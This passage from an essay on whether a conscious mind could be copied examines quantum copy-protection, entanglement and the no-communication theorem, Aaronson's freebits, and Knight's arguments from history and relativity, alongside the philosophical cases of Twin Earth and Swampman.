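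Running the program does not have to use it up. Aaronson points out that a well-designed program gives the right answer with near-certainty, so the gentle measurement lemma applies. This near-certainty also means that Eve learns little beyond the answer itself. In the two-qubit example, by contrast, each result was uncertain and pushed the hidden qubit towards a definite value.

Copy-protecting a program takes more than the no-cloning theorem. The theorem prevents the holder from making another copy of the same quantum state, but a different state, or an ordinary program, might calculate the same function. No scheme can protect a function that people can learn from its outputs. For example, if a program multiplies its input by a secret number, the holder can enter 1, read off the number and write a new program without examining the quantum state.

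A password-checking program is different because it answers "no" to every input but one. If the password has 128 bits, someone who holds the program and tries inputs at random would need around 10³⁸ attempts to find it. Someone with unlimited time could still try every input and write down the answers, so copy-protection always relies on some calculation being too hard to complete, as does the security of Alice's qubits once Eve starts watching.

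Results up to 2026 depend on which functions are involved and what the proof assumes:

- **With an oracle.** An oracle is an imaginary black box that anyone can use but nobody can look inside. Aaronson reports that, with a suitable oracle, it is possible to copy-protect any efficiently computable function that is hard to learn from its outputs. *More is Less* (2026) builds a scheme for unlearnable functions with an oracle that performs a "reflection", an operation that flips the sign of one part of a quantum state. It aims to stop a holder of k copies from producing k + 1 working ones. Real programs have no such boxes.
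- **For particular functions.** Aaronson proposed schemes without an oracle for very simple functions such as password checks. *Less is More* (2025) cites later proofs for some cryptographic functions, which hold even when the attacker has several copies.
- **For "search-puncturable" programs.** These are programs whose maker can remove the answer to one chosen input without making that answer easy to find. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) shows how to protect them under two assumptions. One is that there is a way to scramble quantum programs so that users cannot tell apart two that do the same thing. The other is that some functions are easy to calculate but too hard to reverse, even for quantum computers. An earlier proof also assumed a kind of encryption whose messages nobody can copy, and the new paper shows how to build it without any assumption.

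Nobody has yet shown how to copy-protect every unlearnable program without an oracle. But these results, if their assumptions hold, show that some quantum objects can interact with the world and still be impractical to copy.

To resemble such a program, a mind would have to behave in ways that were unlearnable in the relevant respects. People are partly predictable, but that alone does not settle the question, because someone might learn a friend's habits and still be unable to reproduce all the friend's responses. The brain would also have to keep its protected state intact for as long as the person remained uncopiable. Player and Hore calculated that a Posner molecule could do this for at most 37 minutes, far less than a lifetime.

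The origin of the protection is harder to explain. In *More is Less*, only someone with a secret key can make a protected program, and that person can make as many as they like. No one is known to hold a key to a human brain, and it is not clear why evolution would produce a brain that resisted copying, since no one could scan our ancestors' brains.

Aaronson nevertheless takes the comparison seriously. If identity depends on molecular detail, he says, then "We would all, in effect, be quantumly copy-protected software." Future scanners could still make extremely realistic copies, but the copies would lack something, perhaps enough that a person's experience would not carry over. This claim is stronger than Georgiev's, which requires only that the exact state be uncopiable. Copy-protection would also rule out making a different physical state that functioned the same way. If Chalmers is right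 that experience depends on organization and not on a particular physical state, only copy-protection could keep a mind from being duplicated.

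## Would a duplicate need the original's entanglement with distant things?

A perfect copy of a brain would not be enough if a conscious state also depended on matter outside the brain. Knight's list of obstacles includes entanglement with distant particles that nobody can measure or recreate. In the earlier *Killing Science Fiction*, Knight (2019) went further and argued that such entanglement is essential, because what someone experiences depends on the brain's entanglement with a great deal of matter outside the skull as well as on the brain itself. In Knight's example, a carpenter watches a backhoe move several tons of dirt to level the ground for a house. Knight thinks that storing the same visual information in a second brain would not reproduce the experience, because the original experience was correlated with real dirt.

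### How a brain becomes entangled with distant things

An air molecule that bounces off someone's cheek becomes entangled with it, then spreads the entanglement by hitting other molecules. Light can carry entanglement much further. An atom in a star recoils when it emits a photon, so the atom's motion is entangled with the photon's direction, and a person who sees the photon becomes entangled with the atom too.

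A person can also become linked to a distant particle by seeing the result of a measurement on its entangled partner. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues came close to doing this with the naked eye. They used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a correlated pair. One photon of each pair went to the eye of a volunteer sitting in the dark, and the other went to a camera, which confirmed that the crystal had produced a pair. The volunteer heard two beeps and had to say which one came with the light.

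Three volunteers completed 30,767 trials, and the camera confirmed a single photon in 2,420 of them. In those trials the volunteers were right 51.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and luck would do that well about one time in twenty. When they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which luck would match about once in a thousand. The researchers estimated that the photon triggered a signal in the eye in about 6 per cent of the confirmed trials, so even a perfect observer would have scored about 53 per cent. The evidence is modest, but *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that people can detect single photons.

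### What one half of a pair reveals

Suppose Alice has one qubit of the pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and Bob has the other, a light year away. The reduced state of Alice's qubit is what remains of the joint state when we ignore Bob's qubit. Physicists calculate it with the partial trace, which averages Alice's state over every result Bob could get, weighted by the odds of each.

If Bob measures for 0 or 1, Alice's qubit ends up in |0⟩ half the time and in |1⟩ half the time. Suppose she then tests it for the state cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, where θ can be any angle. The chance that it passes is

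½ cos²θ + ½ sin²θ = ½.

The pair's state can also be written as an equal superposition of "both plus" and "both minus". If Bob measures for plus or minus instead, Alice's qubit ends up in one of those two states, and its chance of passing is

½ × (cos θ + sin θ)²/2 + ½ × (cos θ − sin θ)²/2 = ½.

Alice therefore can't tell which measurement Bob made, or whether he made one at all.

This is an example of the no-communication theorem, which has a short general proof. Any joint state of Alice's qubit and everything on Bob's side can be written as

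|0⟩|b₀⟩ + |1⟩|b₁⟩,

where the squared length of b₀ is the chance that Alice finds 0. Whatever Bob does, with whatever equipment, is a quantum process on his side alone. Such processes never change the length of b₀ or b₁, so Alice's odds stay the same. The argument works equally well if we write the state in terms of plus and minus. It assumes only that nothing Bob does physically reaches Alice's qubit.

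A qubit's reduced state also doesn't specify how the qubit is entangled with its partner. Bob can turn the pair into (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, a different joint state, by flipping a sign on his own qubit. According to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), each qubit has the same completely random reduced state in all four of the standard entangled states used in teleportation. *Open Quantum Systems* (2026) notes that confirming the qubits were in such a state requires access to both.

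### Why nobody can copy the relation

If two qubits are as entangled as possible with each other, neither can be entangled with a third. Physicists call this monogamy, and Kim, Gour and Sanders (2011) derive it from the no-cloning theorem in *Limitations to sharing entanglement*. If qubit A were fully entangled with both B and C, someone could use A to teleport an unknown state to both of them, producing two copies, which the theorem forbids.

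Coffman, Kundu and Wootters, in *Distributed Entanglement*, also worked out how qubits can share partial entanglement. They used a measure called the tangle, written τ, which runs from 0 for no entanglement to 1 for the maximum. For three qubits,

τ(A, B) + τ(A, C) ≤ τ(A, BC),

where the right-hand side is A's entanglement with B and C taken together.

Suppose a qubit B in someone's brain is fully entangled with a distant particle A, and a machine turns B into two qubits, B and C, that are equally entangled with A. Tangle is a measure of entanglement, and A's tangles with B and C can't add up to more than 1, so each is at most ½. A machine can reach this limit by turning |0⟩ into (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into |00⟩. Therefore no machine, even in principle, can copy a brain's full entanglement with a distant particle.

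Entanglement can be moved, just as an unknown state can. If someone teleported the brain's qubit to Mars, the qubit there would become fully entangled with A, and the one on Earth would lose that entanglement.

The monogamy of entanglement also limits how strongly a brain can be entangled with any particular distant object. The particles in warm tissue are heavily entangled with their neighbours, so they can be only weakly entangled with any single particle elsewhere. Most of a brain's entanglement with the outside world is spread thinly over a huge number of things.

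### Copying someone who has seen "up"

Suppose two particles are in the state (|up, up⟩ + |down, down⟩)/√2, so their spins always match. One is in a laboratory and the other is a light year away. An observer measures the nearby particle, reads "up" on a screen and remembers it. If anyone now measures the distant particle in the same direction, the result is certain to be "up".

A scanner then records the observer's wiring, chemistry and firing, including whatever stores the memory of "up", and a Replicator builds a second observer from the data. Both people remember seeing "up", and both will be right about the distant particle. If the screen had shown "down", both would remember "down" and still be right. The copy's memory therefore depends on the measurement result just as the original's does.

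Whether the entanglement remains depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. If measurement makes one of the two terms disappear, the distant particle is "up" once the observer has read the screen. The observer and the particle are then no longer entangled, so the copy lacks nothing in that respect.

On the many-worlds interpretation, both terms remain. After the copying, the state is

(|up⟩|"up"⟩|"up"⟩|up⟩ + |down⟩|"down"⟩|"down"⟩|down⟩)/√2,

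where the symbols stand for the nearby particle, the original's memory, the copy's memory and the distant particle. All four are entangled as a group. But neither person alone is entangled with the distant particle, because each person's memory and the particle behave like a batch in which half the pairs are "up" and half are "down". Coffman and colleagues found the same pattern in the three-qubit state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, where the tangle between any two qubits is zero even though their values always match.

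The original observer's memory and the distant particle were correlated but not entangled before the scan began, because the nearby particle, the screen and the light in the room already held records of "up". The scan therefore did not destroy any entanglement between them, and the copy's memory is correlated with the distant particle in the same way as the original's.

To detect the entanglement, an experimenter would need to test everything that holds a record. For three qubits in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, measuring all of them in the plus/minus basis always gives an even number of minuses. A batch that is half |000⟩ and half |111⟩ gives an even number only half the time. If the experimenter leaves out even one qubit, the difference disappears. The corresponding test on the observer would have to treat a living brain as a superposition of remembering "up" and remembering "down", and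 include any light that had already left the laboratory.

The example also answers part of Knight's argument about the carpenter. If a scanner copies the carpenter's memory of level ground, the duplicate's memory is correlated with the real ground too, since both men would remember rough ground if the backhoe had never come. A brain that formed by chance, with no connection to the building site, would lack this correlation. Knight's argument therefore works better against accidental duplicates than against scanned copies.

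Knight would reply that the duplicate still lacks the right history. On this view, a physical state contains the record of every past measurement, because the correlations that measurements create never disappear. This holds for a completely isolated system that evolves without collapse, because two different quantum states can't become the same state in such a system. But brains are not isolated. When an ordinary computer erases a bit, information about its old value passes into the surroundings as heat, and the bit keeps no trace of it. Two brains with different pasts could similarly end up in the same reduced state while the differences survived elsewhere. Knight's argument works only if the surroundings are part of the conscious state's physical basis, which is the point in dispute.

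### Could experience depend on the larger whole?

A copy doesn't need the original's distant entanglement to have the same experience if a conscious state depends only on the brain's reduced state. But if it depends on the joint state of the brain and distant things, no copy could share the original's whole relation to those things.

Quantum mechanics gives some support to the idea that wholes matter more than parts. In *Quantum holism*, Ismael and Schaffer (2016) call two things nonseparable if their individual states and the spatial relations between them do not determine the state of the pair. Alice's and Bob's qubits are nonseparable.

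Ismael and Schaffer then ask why the results match. When two lamps go out together, people look for a blown fuse, and the halves of a torn playing card match because they were once a single card. Bell's theorem rules out an explanation like the torn card's for entangled particles, unless some influence travels faster than light or backwards in time. Ismael and Schaffer therefore suggest that the two particles are fragments of a more fundamental whole, much as two people's stories about "a friend in Chapel Hill" may match because both are about the same friend.

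Schaffer's *Monism* (2010) extends the argument to the entire universe. Everything interacted at the Big Bang, and the basic equation of quantum mechanics preserves and spreads the resulting entanglement. If the universe has a single quantum state, that state is almost certainly entangled, and Schaffer concludes that the cosmos is the one fundamental object. The argument holds only if no collapse breaks up the entanglement. Calosi replies that whether quantum mechanics supports monism depends on how it is interpreted.

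The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* raises the further difficulty that entanglement depends on how one divides a system into parts. In an isolated hydrogen atom, the electron and the proton are entangled, but the atom's overall motion and the relative motion of its two particles are not. One therefore has to decide what the real parts are before drawing conclusions about wholes. Also, if a quantum state only describes the chances of various measurement results, we may learn little about what exists from the fact that it can't be divided into a separate state for each part.

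Even if Schaffer is right about the cosmos, a mind need not depend on all of it. Ismael and Schaffer point out that the state of the whole universe determines the reduced state of every part. On their view a brain's reduced state is real but derived, and an experience could still depend on it. *Monism* mentions the old idea that a circle comes before its semicircles, which exist only once someone draws a diameter. But a small circle and a larger pattern can contain the same semicircle. Likewise, a second brain could have the same reduced state as the first while belonging to a different whole.

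To show that distant entanglement prevents duplication, a holist must therefore also claim that experience depends on features of the whole entangled system that the brain's reduced state leaves out.

### The case that experience is intrinsic

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, regardless of anything else. Philosophers have trouble defining the idea precisely, but having a certain shape is a standard example, whereas being someone's aunt depends on other people. Integrated information theory, for instance, treats consciousness as intrinsic, since it identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself. Dreams also give the idea some support, because a sleeper can see red when nothing red is nearby. (This doesn't settle the matter, since a dreaming brain is still entangled with its surroundings.)

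The no-communication theorem provides a stronger argument. Suppose Alice's experience of red depended on the joint state of her brain and Bob's distant qubit. Bob could then change her experience by flipping a sign in that state. But the flip would not change the probability of any event in her brain, so she would be no more likely to say that the red looked different, hesitate, or form a memory of a change. If she could reliably notice and report the difference, Bob could send her messages faster than light.

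Timing is also a problem. According to special relativity, if light could not travel between Bob's flip and a moment in Alice's life, there is no fact about which came first. There would then be no fact about whether she had the old experience or the new one at that moment, unless one frame of reference were privileged. Ismael and Schaffer make a similar objection to the idea that one measurement instantly causes the result of another.

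A holist could accept that experiences sometimes differ in ways no one could ever notice or report. Seth raises a related possibility when discussing neural replacement, but that involves a change in the brain, whereas here nothing in the brain would change. Molecules constantly alter the brain's entanglement with the outside world, so if experience followed every detail of that entanglement, it would change almost continuously without affecting thought or behaviour. If experience followed only broad correlations, such as a memory of "up" matching a distant particle, a copy could have those too.

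These arguments support the view that experience depends on the brain's reduced state, or on something even coarser. They do not prove it, because no law of physics specifies which physical facts produce experience.

### What evidence could help?

One could send people single photons, some taken from entangled pairs and others drawn from a random batch with the same reduced state, and ask whether the two kinds looked different. Quantum theory predicts the same probability of each answer for both kinds, so it would be wrong if people could tell them apart. If they could not, someone who believed that experiences can differ unnoticeably could still maintain that these did.

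Holmes, Victora and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*, proposed testing how people perceive photons in a superposition and using a person as a detector in a Bell test, which checks whether distant measurements match more closely than any ordinary common cause allows. A successful Bell test would show that human reports can be part of quantum correlations, but not that experience depends on entanglement, because the experimenters would compare ordinary records of what people said.

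Such experiments would also be slow. In Tinsley and colleagues' study, 2,420 confirmed photons gave a standard error of about one percentage point. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take a hundred times as many confirmed photons, which would require about three million trials. At roughly 2.5 seconds per trial, that is three months of continuous watching.

Evidence about collapse could be more useful. If experiments showed that large superpositions collapse, as Penrose believes, an observer would stop being entangled with the distant particle soon after reading the screen, and the argument for a universally entangled cosmos would weaken. If ever larger objects stayed in superposition, the many-worlds description and Schaffer's premise would both become more plausible. Even then, the choice between the reduced state and the larger whole would remain philosophical, because the two views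 predict the same behaviour.

Entanglement could still be an obstacle if the brain stored qubits entangled with distant partners and used them later without measuring them first, as in Gidney's imaginary brains, which keep exchanging entangled pairs. A copy without that entanglement might behave differently from the original when its results were compared with a distant partner's. But nobody has found a brain that does this, and ordinary seeing and remembering turn entanglement into records that a scanner can copy.

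## Could some of the information lie far from the brain?

A copy of a brain would also be incomplete if distant particles held some of the ordinary information about the conscious state. This is the first obstacle on Knight's list. Those particles might already have left the brain or still be on their way to it. The missing information might also lie in the person's past and surroundings.

### Light that nobody can catch

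The equations of quantum mechanics run equally well backwards, so anyone who controlled every part of a system could in principle undo what had happened to it. Suppose a photon in state |0⟩ meets a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and flips to |1⟩ if the qubit is 1. The pair is then in the state α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, and the photon holds a record of the qubit. Repeating the operation flips the photon back, which gives

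(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩.

The record is gone, and the qubit is back in its original state. But this works only for someone who has the photon. If the photon has escaped into empty space, nobody can catch up with it, and the change to the qubit is permanent.

A human head gives off roughly 4 × 10²¹ infrared photons a second as heat. Air and walls absorb most of them, but on a clear night some pass through the atmosphere. By the end of a tenth-of-a-second glimpse of red, the escaping photons emitted at its start are 30,000 kilometres away. Because almost the entire night sky is black, Knight concludes that we can treat virtually every photon that leaves for space as lost for good. He suggests that if only irreversible processes can produce consciousness, it may be impossible to read or copy the physical state behind it, because some of the information is in those photons.

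This conflates reversing what happened in a brain, which would require the photons, with building a second brain in the same present state, which would not. As Knight says, if a conscious state can never recur, then something about it must be irreversible. But many irreversible things happen repeatedly, such as the scrambling of eggs.

By the no-communication theorem, nothing that happens to the lost photons can change the probability of any later event in the brain, either. They matter only if experience depends on more than the brain's present state, and Knight offers no separate reason to think it does.

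### Consciousness and the arrow of time

Aaronson gives a more developed version of the idea in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk. He suggests that a system can be conscious only if it "participates" in the arrow of time, meaning that it constantly amplifies microscopic fluctuations into stable records that nobody can undo. He does not think this is enough for consciousness, and he admits that he has no convincing argument from first principles for the requirement. The proposal is appealing because it would dissolve several puzzles.

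In one puzzle, a quantum computer simulates someone's thoughts and then runs the simulation backwards, erasing every trace. The question is whether anyone had those thoughts once, twice or not at all. Under Aaronson's condition, the answer is "not at all", because the computer can reverse the simulation only if no information about it has leaked out.

He calls an event irreversible in the strict sense if information about it is spreading outwards and nobody can ever gather it up again, which is the same test he uses for macrofacts. In this talk he ties the test to the accelerating expansion of the universe. Because of that expansion, light that leaves us now will eventually cross a horizon from which it can never return.

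A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether a reversible quantum computer would become conscious if a single photon escaped from it. Aaronson replied that irreversibility is only one requirement for consciousness, and that one photon carries away only a few qubits of information.

The reader then added a mirror and a radioactive device that randomly determines whether the mirror reflects the escaping photons, keeping the whole process reversible, or lets them go. Aaronson called this the hardest question anyone had asked so far. He was inclined to say that the machine is not conscious in either case, because someone could have reversed it. He accepted that if aliens could seal the Earth inside a perfectly reflecting boundary without harming anyone, the same reasoning would imply that we are not conscious. Since we take ourselves to be conscious, his proposal would then be wrong. He expects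 that any real mirror would leak or disintegrate long before anything inside could reverse itself. He also accepted that finding out whether something meets the condition might require looking billions of years ahead.

I find this hard to believe, because a mirror beyond Pluto would not change what happens in someone's head tonight. A milder condition would require only that the brain keep losing information to its immediate surroundings, for example as heat, whatever happens to that heat later.

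Neither condition prevents duplication, because a duplicate brain would give off heat and light too. In Aaronson's talk, the obstacle to copying is that the fluctuations a brain amplifies may depend on details, such as the spins of particular particles, that nobody can measure without disturbing them. When asked whether most large objects already meet his condition, he distinguished giving off heat irreversibly from being impossible to copy. A laptop gives off heat irreversibly, but an engineer can copy it because its transistor voltages are enough to predict everything it will do. If brains can't be copied, the reason is the no-cloning theorem and quantum states inside the head, not the photons out in space.

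Another reader asked which parts of a person a copy would lack. Aaronson guessed that memory, temper, intellectual abilities and ways of moving could be copied in principle, but not "the consciousness itself" and perhaps not some microscopic details that might affect a few future choices. He also allowed that a copy on Mars might have its own consciousness, similar to his but not continuous with it. His guess is therefore mainly about whether he would wake up on Mars, and it leaves open whether the copy's experience could be just like his.

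### Quantum states from the early universe

Information still on its way to the brain is central to what Aaronson calls the freebit picture. He developed it to ask whether a machine could ever predict a person's choices, or even give reliable odds on them.

Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't prevent that kind of prediction, because physicists can calculate the odds that a radioactive atom will decay. Aaronson needs a deeper kind of uncertainty, for which nobody can calculate the odds. Almost everyone would agree on the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but not on the chance that humans will contact extraterrestrials within 500 years. Economists call the second kind "Knightian" uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

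A freebit is a qubit that remains uncertain in this way even under the best physical description anyone could obtain. It must be a qubit because a machine could read an ordinary bit. It must also have no cause that a machine could measure. Aaronson imagines physicists who detect a beam of photons whose polarization, the direction in which the light vibrates, has a slight vertical bias that drifts for no known reason. Freebits might be responsible. Then the physicists discover that the beam comes from a drifting laser in another room. Even if freebits once influenced the laser, a machine could have measured the laser and ignored everything before it.

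Aaronson calls a cause like the laser a "past macroscopic determinant". A freebit's history must run back to the early universe without passing through one.

His best-known candidate is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that began its journey about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Its photons produce a few per cent of the static on an old television set. They interact readily with matter, and physicists believe that many of them have kept their quantum states ever since. But Aaronson raises two objections himself:

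- The 380,000-year gap needs explaining. The hot gas that released the photons might itself count as a readable cause, like the laser, and it is unclear how a qubit could have survived from the Big Bang until then.
- Someone deep in a mine receives almost none of this radiation, and it would be odd if people lost their freedom by going underground.

He concludes that the radiation could be at most one link in the chain. To find out whether any freebits reach us, we would need something like a complete list of the physically possible routes from the early universe to the present.

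The radiation is also very weak. At most about 3 × 10¹⁵ of its photons strike a person's head each second, roughly a million times fewer than the head emits. Each of these incoming photons carries about a fortieth of the typical thermal energy at body temperature, and water in the skin absorbs it within about a millimetre. Any influence on a neuron in the brain would have to begin in the skin and persist through far larger random disturbances on the way.

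The physicist Victor Stenger objected more generally that the Big Bang was so hot that the universe must have started in a random state containing no interesting information. Aaronson replies that entropy, or disorder, has been increasing ever since, so the early universe must have been highly ordered in some way, probably in its gravity. Physicists don't yet understand gravity well enough to say what information it held then.

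According to Aaronson, several findings would refute the freebit picture:

- People turn out to be as predictable as comets.
- Physicists find a simple description of the universe's initial state, and it lets them calculate the odds of any event in our own future.
- Microscopic events take so long to influence a decision that the connection becomes meaningless.
- The events that influence a brain also leave traces elsewhere, which a machine could read without touching the brain.
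- Every quantum state that influences a brain has a readable cause, like the laser.

He concedes that a determined supporter could always hope for effects over longer times. But the longer the delay, the less the picture would explain about people's choices.

Even if freebits exist, they would not prevent someone from duplicating a present conscious state. A photon still travelling towards a person isn't part of their brain and can affect only later experiences. Once it arrives, it may leave a quantum state in the head that the no-cloning theorem protects, but that state is no longer far away. If the brain amplifies that state into a neuron's firing, a scanner can read the result.

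Aaronson's own "gerbil objection" also applies here. He imagines a computer program that converses as well as a person and breaks ties between options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. Replacing the gerbil with a random-number generator would not change the program. Aaronson answers that the source of unpredictability in a brain may be impossible to separate from the brain's thinking. That could be true of quantum states mixed in with the neurons, but a photon that has not yet arrived is as separate from the brain as the gerbil is from the program.

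### A theorem about history

In 2019 Knight argued that the past is part of what makes a conscious state what it is. His Unique History Theorem states that every conscious state uniquely determines its history from any earlier conscious state, apart from brief lapses of perhaps a second. On this view, two different streams of experience, whether in two people or as alternatives for one person, could never end in the same conscious state. Knight concludes that nobody can repeat a conscious state, create one from scratch, copy one by duplicating a brain, or erase a memory by resetting someone's mind.

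One of his examples is a random quantum error in a tax office computer that determines whether a man receives a cheque for $1,000 or a demand for $1,000. If he receives the cheque, he drives to the bank and has a car accident. If he receives the demand, he angrily kicks a hole in a wall and finds gold behind it. It is hard to imagine these two lives ever leading to exactly the same experience.

It is much easier to imagine two histories leading to the same conscious state when the difference between them is small. Suppose a screen briefly shows either A or B, depending on an electron's spin, and the observer then forgets which letter it was. To rule out a shared later state, Knight introduces "lag", the number of quantum results that have affected a person's physical state but not their conscious state. He says lag can naturally rise by at most one with each new result, because the person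 either registers the result or doesn't. If someone noticed a result and then lost every trace of it from experience, lag would jump from zero to two or more in a single step, which he considers unnatural.

But lag can jump like this only when a conscious state loses its connection to a past result, so the rule against jumps assumes what Knight is trying to prove. He admits he has not shown that such a loss violates physics, although he says in a footnote that it probably does. Sedatives such as midazolam come close to producing such a loss, because patients can talk during a procedure and remember nothing of it afterwards. Knight could reply that some faint trace still affects their later experience, but nothing in physics requires this.

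A simple count makes the theorem harder to accept. Suppose someone notices one random yes-or-no result every second for 16 hours a day. After 80 years, they have noticed about 1.7 billion results, which could have come out in 2¹·⁷ ᵇⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ different ways. If each sequence has to lead to a different conscious state, a single moment of experience, such as a glimpse of red, would have to contain about 1.7 billion bits about the person's past. The brain's synapses could probably store that much, but there is no sign that one moment of experience contains it. If it contains less, some different histories must end in the same conscious state.

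Knight's lottery argument has a similar weakness. A gambler who wants to guarantee a win has someone build, from other matter, a person in the conscious state he would have after winning. Knight says that the built state has no history, whereas the gambler would reach the same state by living through the draw. One state would then both have a history and lack one. But a thing's history need not be part of its present state. A perfect forgery can be physically identical to a genuine banknote, although only the genuine one came from the mint.

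Even if the theorem is true, it doesn't rule out a scanned copy. If a conscious state determines its history, it must contain enough information to reconstruct that history, and an accurate copy would contain the same information, just as a photocopied diary describes the same year as the original. To rule out a copy, Knight would also have to assume that the copy must have lived through the events itself, which is a separate assumption about what makes two conscious states the same.

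### Twin Earth and Swampman

Philosophers have their own reasons for thinking that some facts about a mind depend on things outside the head. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart, an Earth man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both say "water". Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, although neither man's brain differs in any way that bears on the word. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so the two men can't be exact physical duplicates, but the argument works equally well with a metal.)

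Putnam also pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Tyler Burge and others extended the point from words to thoughts.

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment concerns the past instead of the surroundings. Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, and by coincidence it also turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it doesn't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean what he meant by "house", because it never learned the word. He doubted that it had any thoughts.

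Both arguments concern what a mental state is about, which may be different from what it feels like. Water would look as clear and taste as fresh to Oscar's double. Someone built to remember winning the lottery could feel the full thrill of it, even though the memory was false. If the feeling depends only on the present brain, a conscious state could still be duplicated even if Putnam and Davidson are both right. The duplicate would have the same experience, although some of its thoughts would be about different things.

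There is also a stronger case that a scanned copy's words have meaning than that Swampman's do, because the copy's use of "house" comes, through the scan, from someone who learned the word by living in one. In Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning, biological functions are passed down through copying, so a scanned copy could arguably inherit them while Swampman could not.

Some philosophers deny that what an experience feels like can vary independently of what it represents. Fred Dretske held that the feeling depends on what the experience represents, which depends on the function evolution gave the senses. Swampman's eyes did not evolve, so Dretske accepted that he sees and feels nothing. He compared Swampman to a replica of his old Toyota assembled by a freak storm. If the needle on the replica's fuel gauge doesn't move when the tank is filled, the gauge isn't broken, because it was never given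 the function of measuring fuel. Ned Block argued that feeling and representation can vary independently. He imagined a planet where all the colours are reversed and a visitor whose lenses reverse them back. The sky would look blue to him as it always had, even after years there had made his word "blue" refer to the sky's real colour, yellow.

Naive realists disagree with the distinction for another reason. They think that when someone sees a tree, the tree itself is part of the experience. This is close to Knight's claim about the carpenter who watches a backhoe level the ground, and it would mean that copying the carpenter's brain was not enough. But adding a similar backhoe and similar dirt could give the duplicate the same kind of experience. Only an experience of that particular dirt would be impossible to reproduce elsewhere.

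Physicists' counterpart to Swampman is the Boltzmann brain, which would form by chance from random particles in the distant future. Aaronson suggests that it would lack consciousness, because by then the universe would have lost every trace of its initial state and run out of freebits. If so, a Boltzmann brain, like Dretske's Swampman, could match a living brain and still feel nothing because of its origin.

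Dretske's view has an awkward consequence if Swampman survives. Either its visual states acquire a function after enough years of using its eyes and it begins to see, or it never sees anything, however long it lives. If it does begin to see, no event in its brain would mark the change, and it would have been praising sunsets before it could see them. Chalmers objected to fading experience for much the same reason, but in his case experience faded as neurons were replaced. Swampman's brain would not need to differ from an ordinary person's at any stage.

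## Can duplication be ruled out without naming the obstacle?

A proof can show that something is impossible without showing what prevents it. Knight's argument from relativity is meant to be such a proof. Knight assumes that two copies of one person's conscious state exist and tries to derive a contradiction, using no neuroscience and almost no quantum mechanics. The physical obstacles listed afterwards are guesses about what would prevent duplication.

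### The three premises

The 2025 paper makes three assumptions:

- Supervenience: some physical state, smaller than the universe, is enough by itself to produce a given conscious state of a given person.
- Identity: that person persists. If the physical state develops into another one that also produces a conscious state, the same person has both.
- Copiability: the physical state can exist again elsewhere in space or time without stopping other instances of it from developing in their own way.

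Knight counts the person as part of the conscious state, so Supervenience implies that a brain state that is enough for Alice's glimpse of red is also enough to make the person seeing red Alice. Anyone who rebuilt that brain state would therefore rebuild Alice, not just someone who feels like her.

### Alice on Earth and Alice on Mars

Suppose a scanner records the physical basis of Alice's conscious state while her eyes are closed, then destroys the original. One machine builds a copy on Earth and another builds one on Mars. When the planets are closest, light takes about three minutes to travel between them. If the copies wake at about the same time, nothing that happens to one can affect the other during their first three minutes awake.

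Knight finds it odd but not contradictory that Alice exists in two places and has the same experience in each, while both copies keep their eyes closed and their brain states match. Then the copies open their eyes, and one sees a lake while the other sees a desert. Knight asks whether Alice now experiences neither scene, both, or only one.

Alice can't be neither copy, because each would have been Alice if it had been the only one. If only the Earth copy existed, Alice would see the lake, and a copy on Mars is too far away to change that.

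Knight rejects the answer "both" because the Earth copy's experience depends entirely on matter on Earth. No light from the Martian desert has reached Earth, so the desert can't be part of what Alice experiences there.

The claim that only one copy is Alice fails because no physical rule could single that copy out. The rule can't be that Alice is the copy that woke first, because under relativity there is no fact about which one did. Closeness to the original in spacetime could pick out one copy, but no signal could reach the other in time to stop it from being Alice.

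Knight argues that keeping the copies in the same room, where signals can pass between them, would not avoid the problem, because if making two distant copies is impossible, the impossibility must lie in making them and not in the distance.

### Copies made one after the other

Repeating a state later raises a similar problem. Suppose a machine builds one copy of Alice in 2030 and another in 2050. Here the earlier copy could influence the later one, but Knight still rejects all three answers.

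The 2050 copy's physical basis is enough for it to be Alice, whatever happened in 2030, so "neither" fails as before. If Alice experiences both futures, Knight argues, she must experience them as simultaneous, because both begin from the same conscious state with the same feeling of "now". What she experiences in 2030 would then depend partly on events in 2050. If she experiences only one future, whether it is the 2030 copy's would depend on whether anybody builds another copy 20 years later. Either way, an effect would come before its cause. The only way to avoid this is for Alice to experience nothing until nobody can make any more copies, and in that case her states can't be copied.

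The step about "now" is weak. Two experiences can both feel like the present but happen at different times, just as two clocks can both read noon 20 years apart. The 2050 copy would wake up mistakenly believing it was still the time of the scan.

### Two versions of the conclusion

In the 2020 paper, Knight used only two premises, because Supervenience already included the claim that the person persists. He concluded that the argument refuted copying. In a revised abstract deposited in February 2022, he listed persisting identity as a separate assumption and described it as incompatible with copying. The 2025 paper keeps this form, concluding that people can't both persist and have conscious states that can be copied.

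The later version is more accurate, since a contradiction between premises does not show which one is false. Knight still thinks Copiability is false. He adds that the answer matters little to someone who hopes for a copy of himself, because if nothing physical determines who a person is, copying something physical cannot bring that person back.

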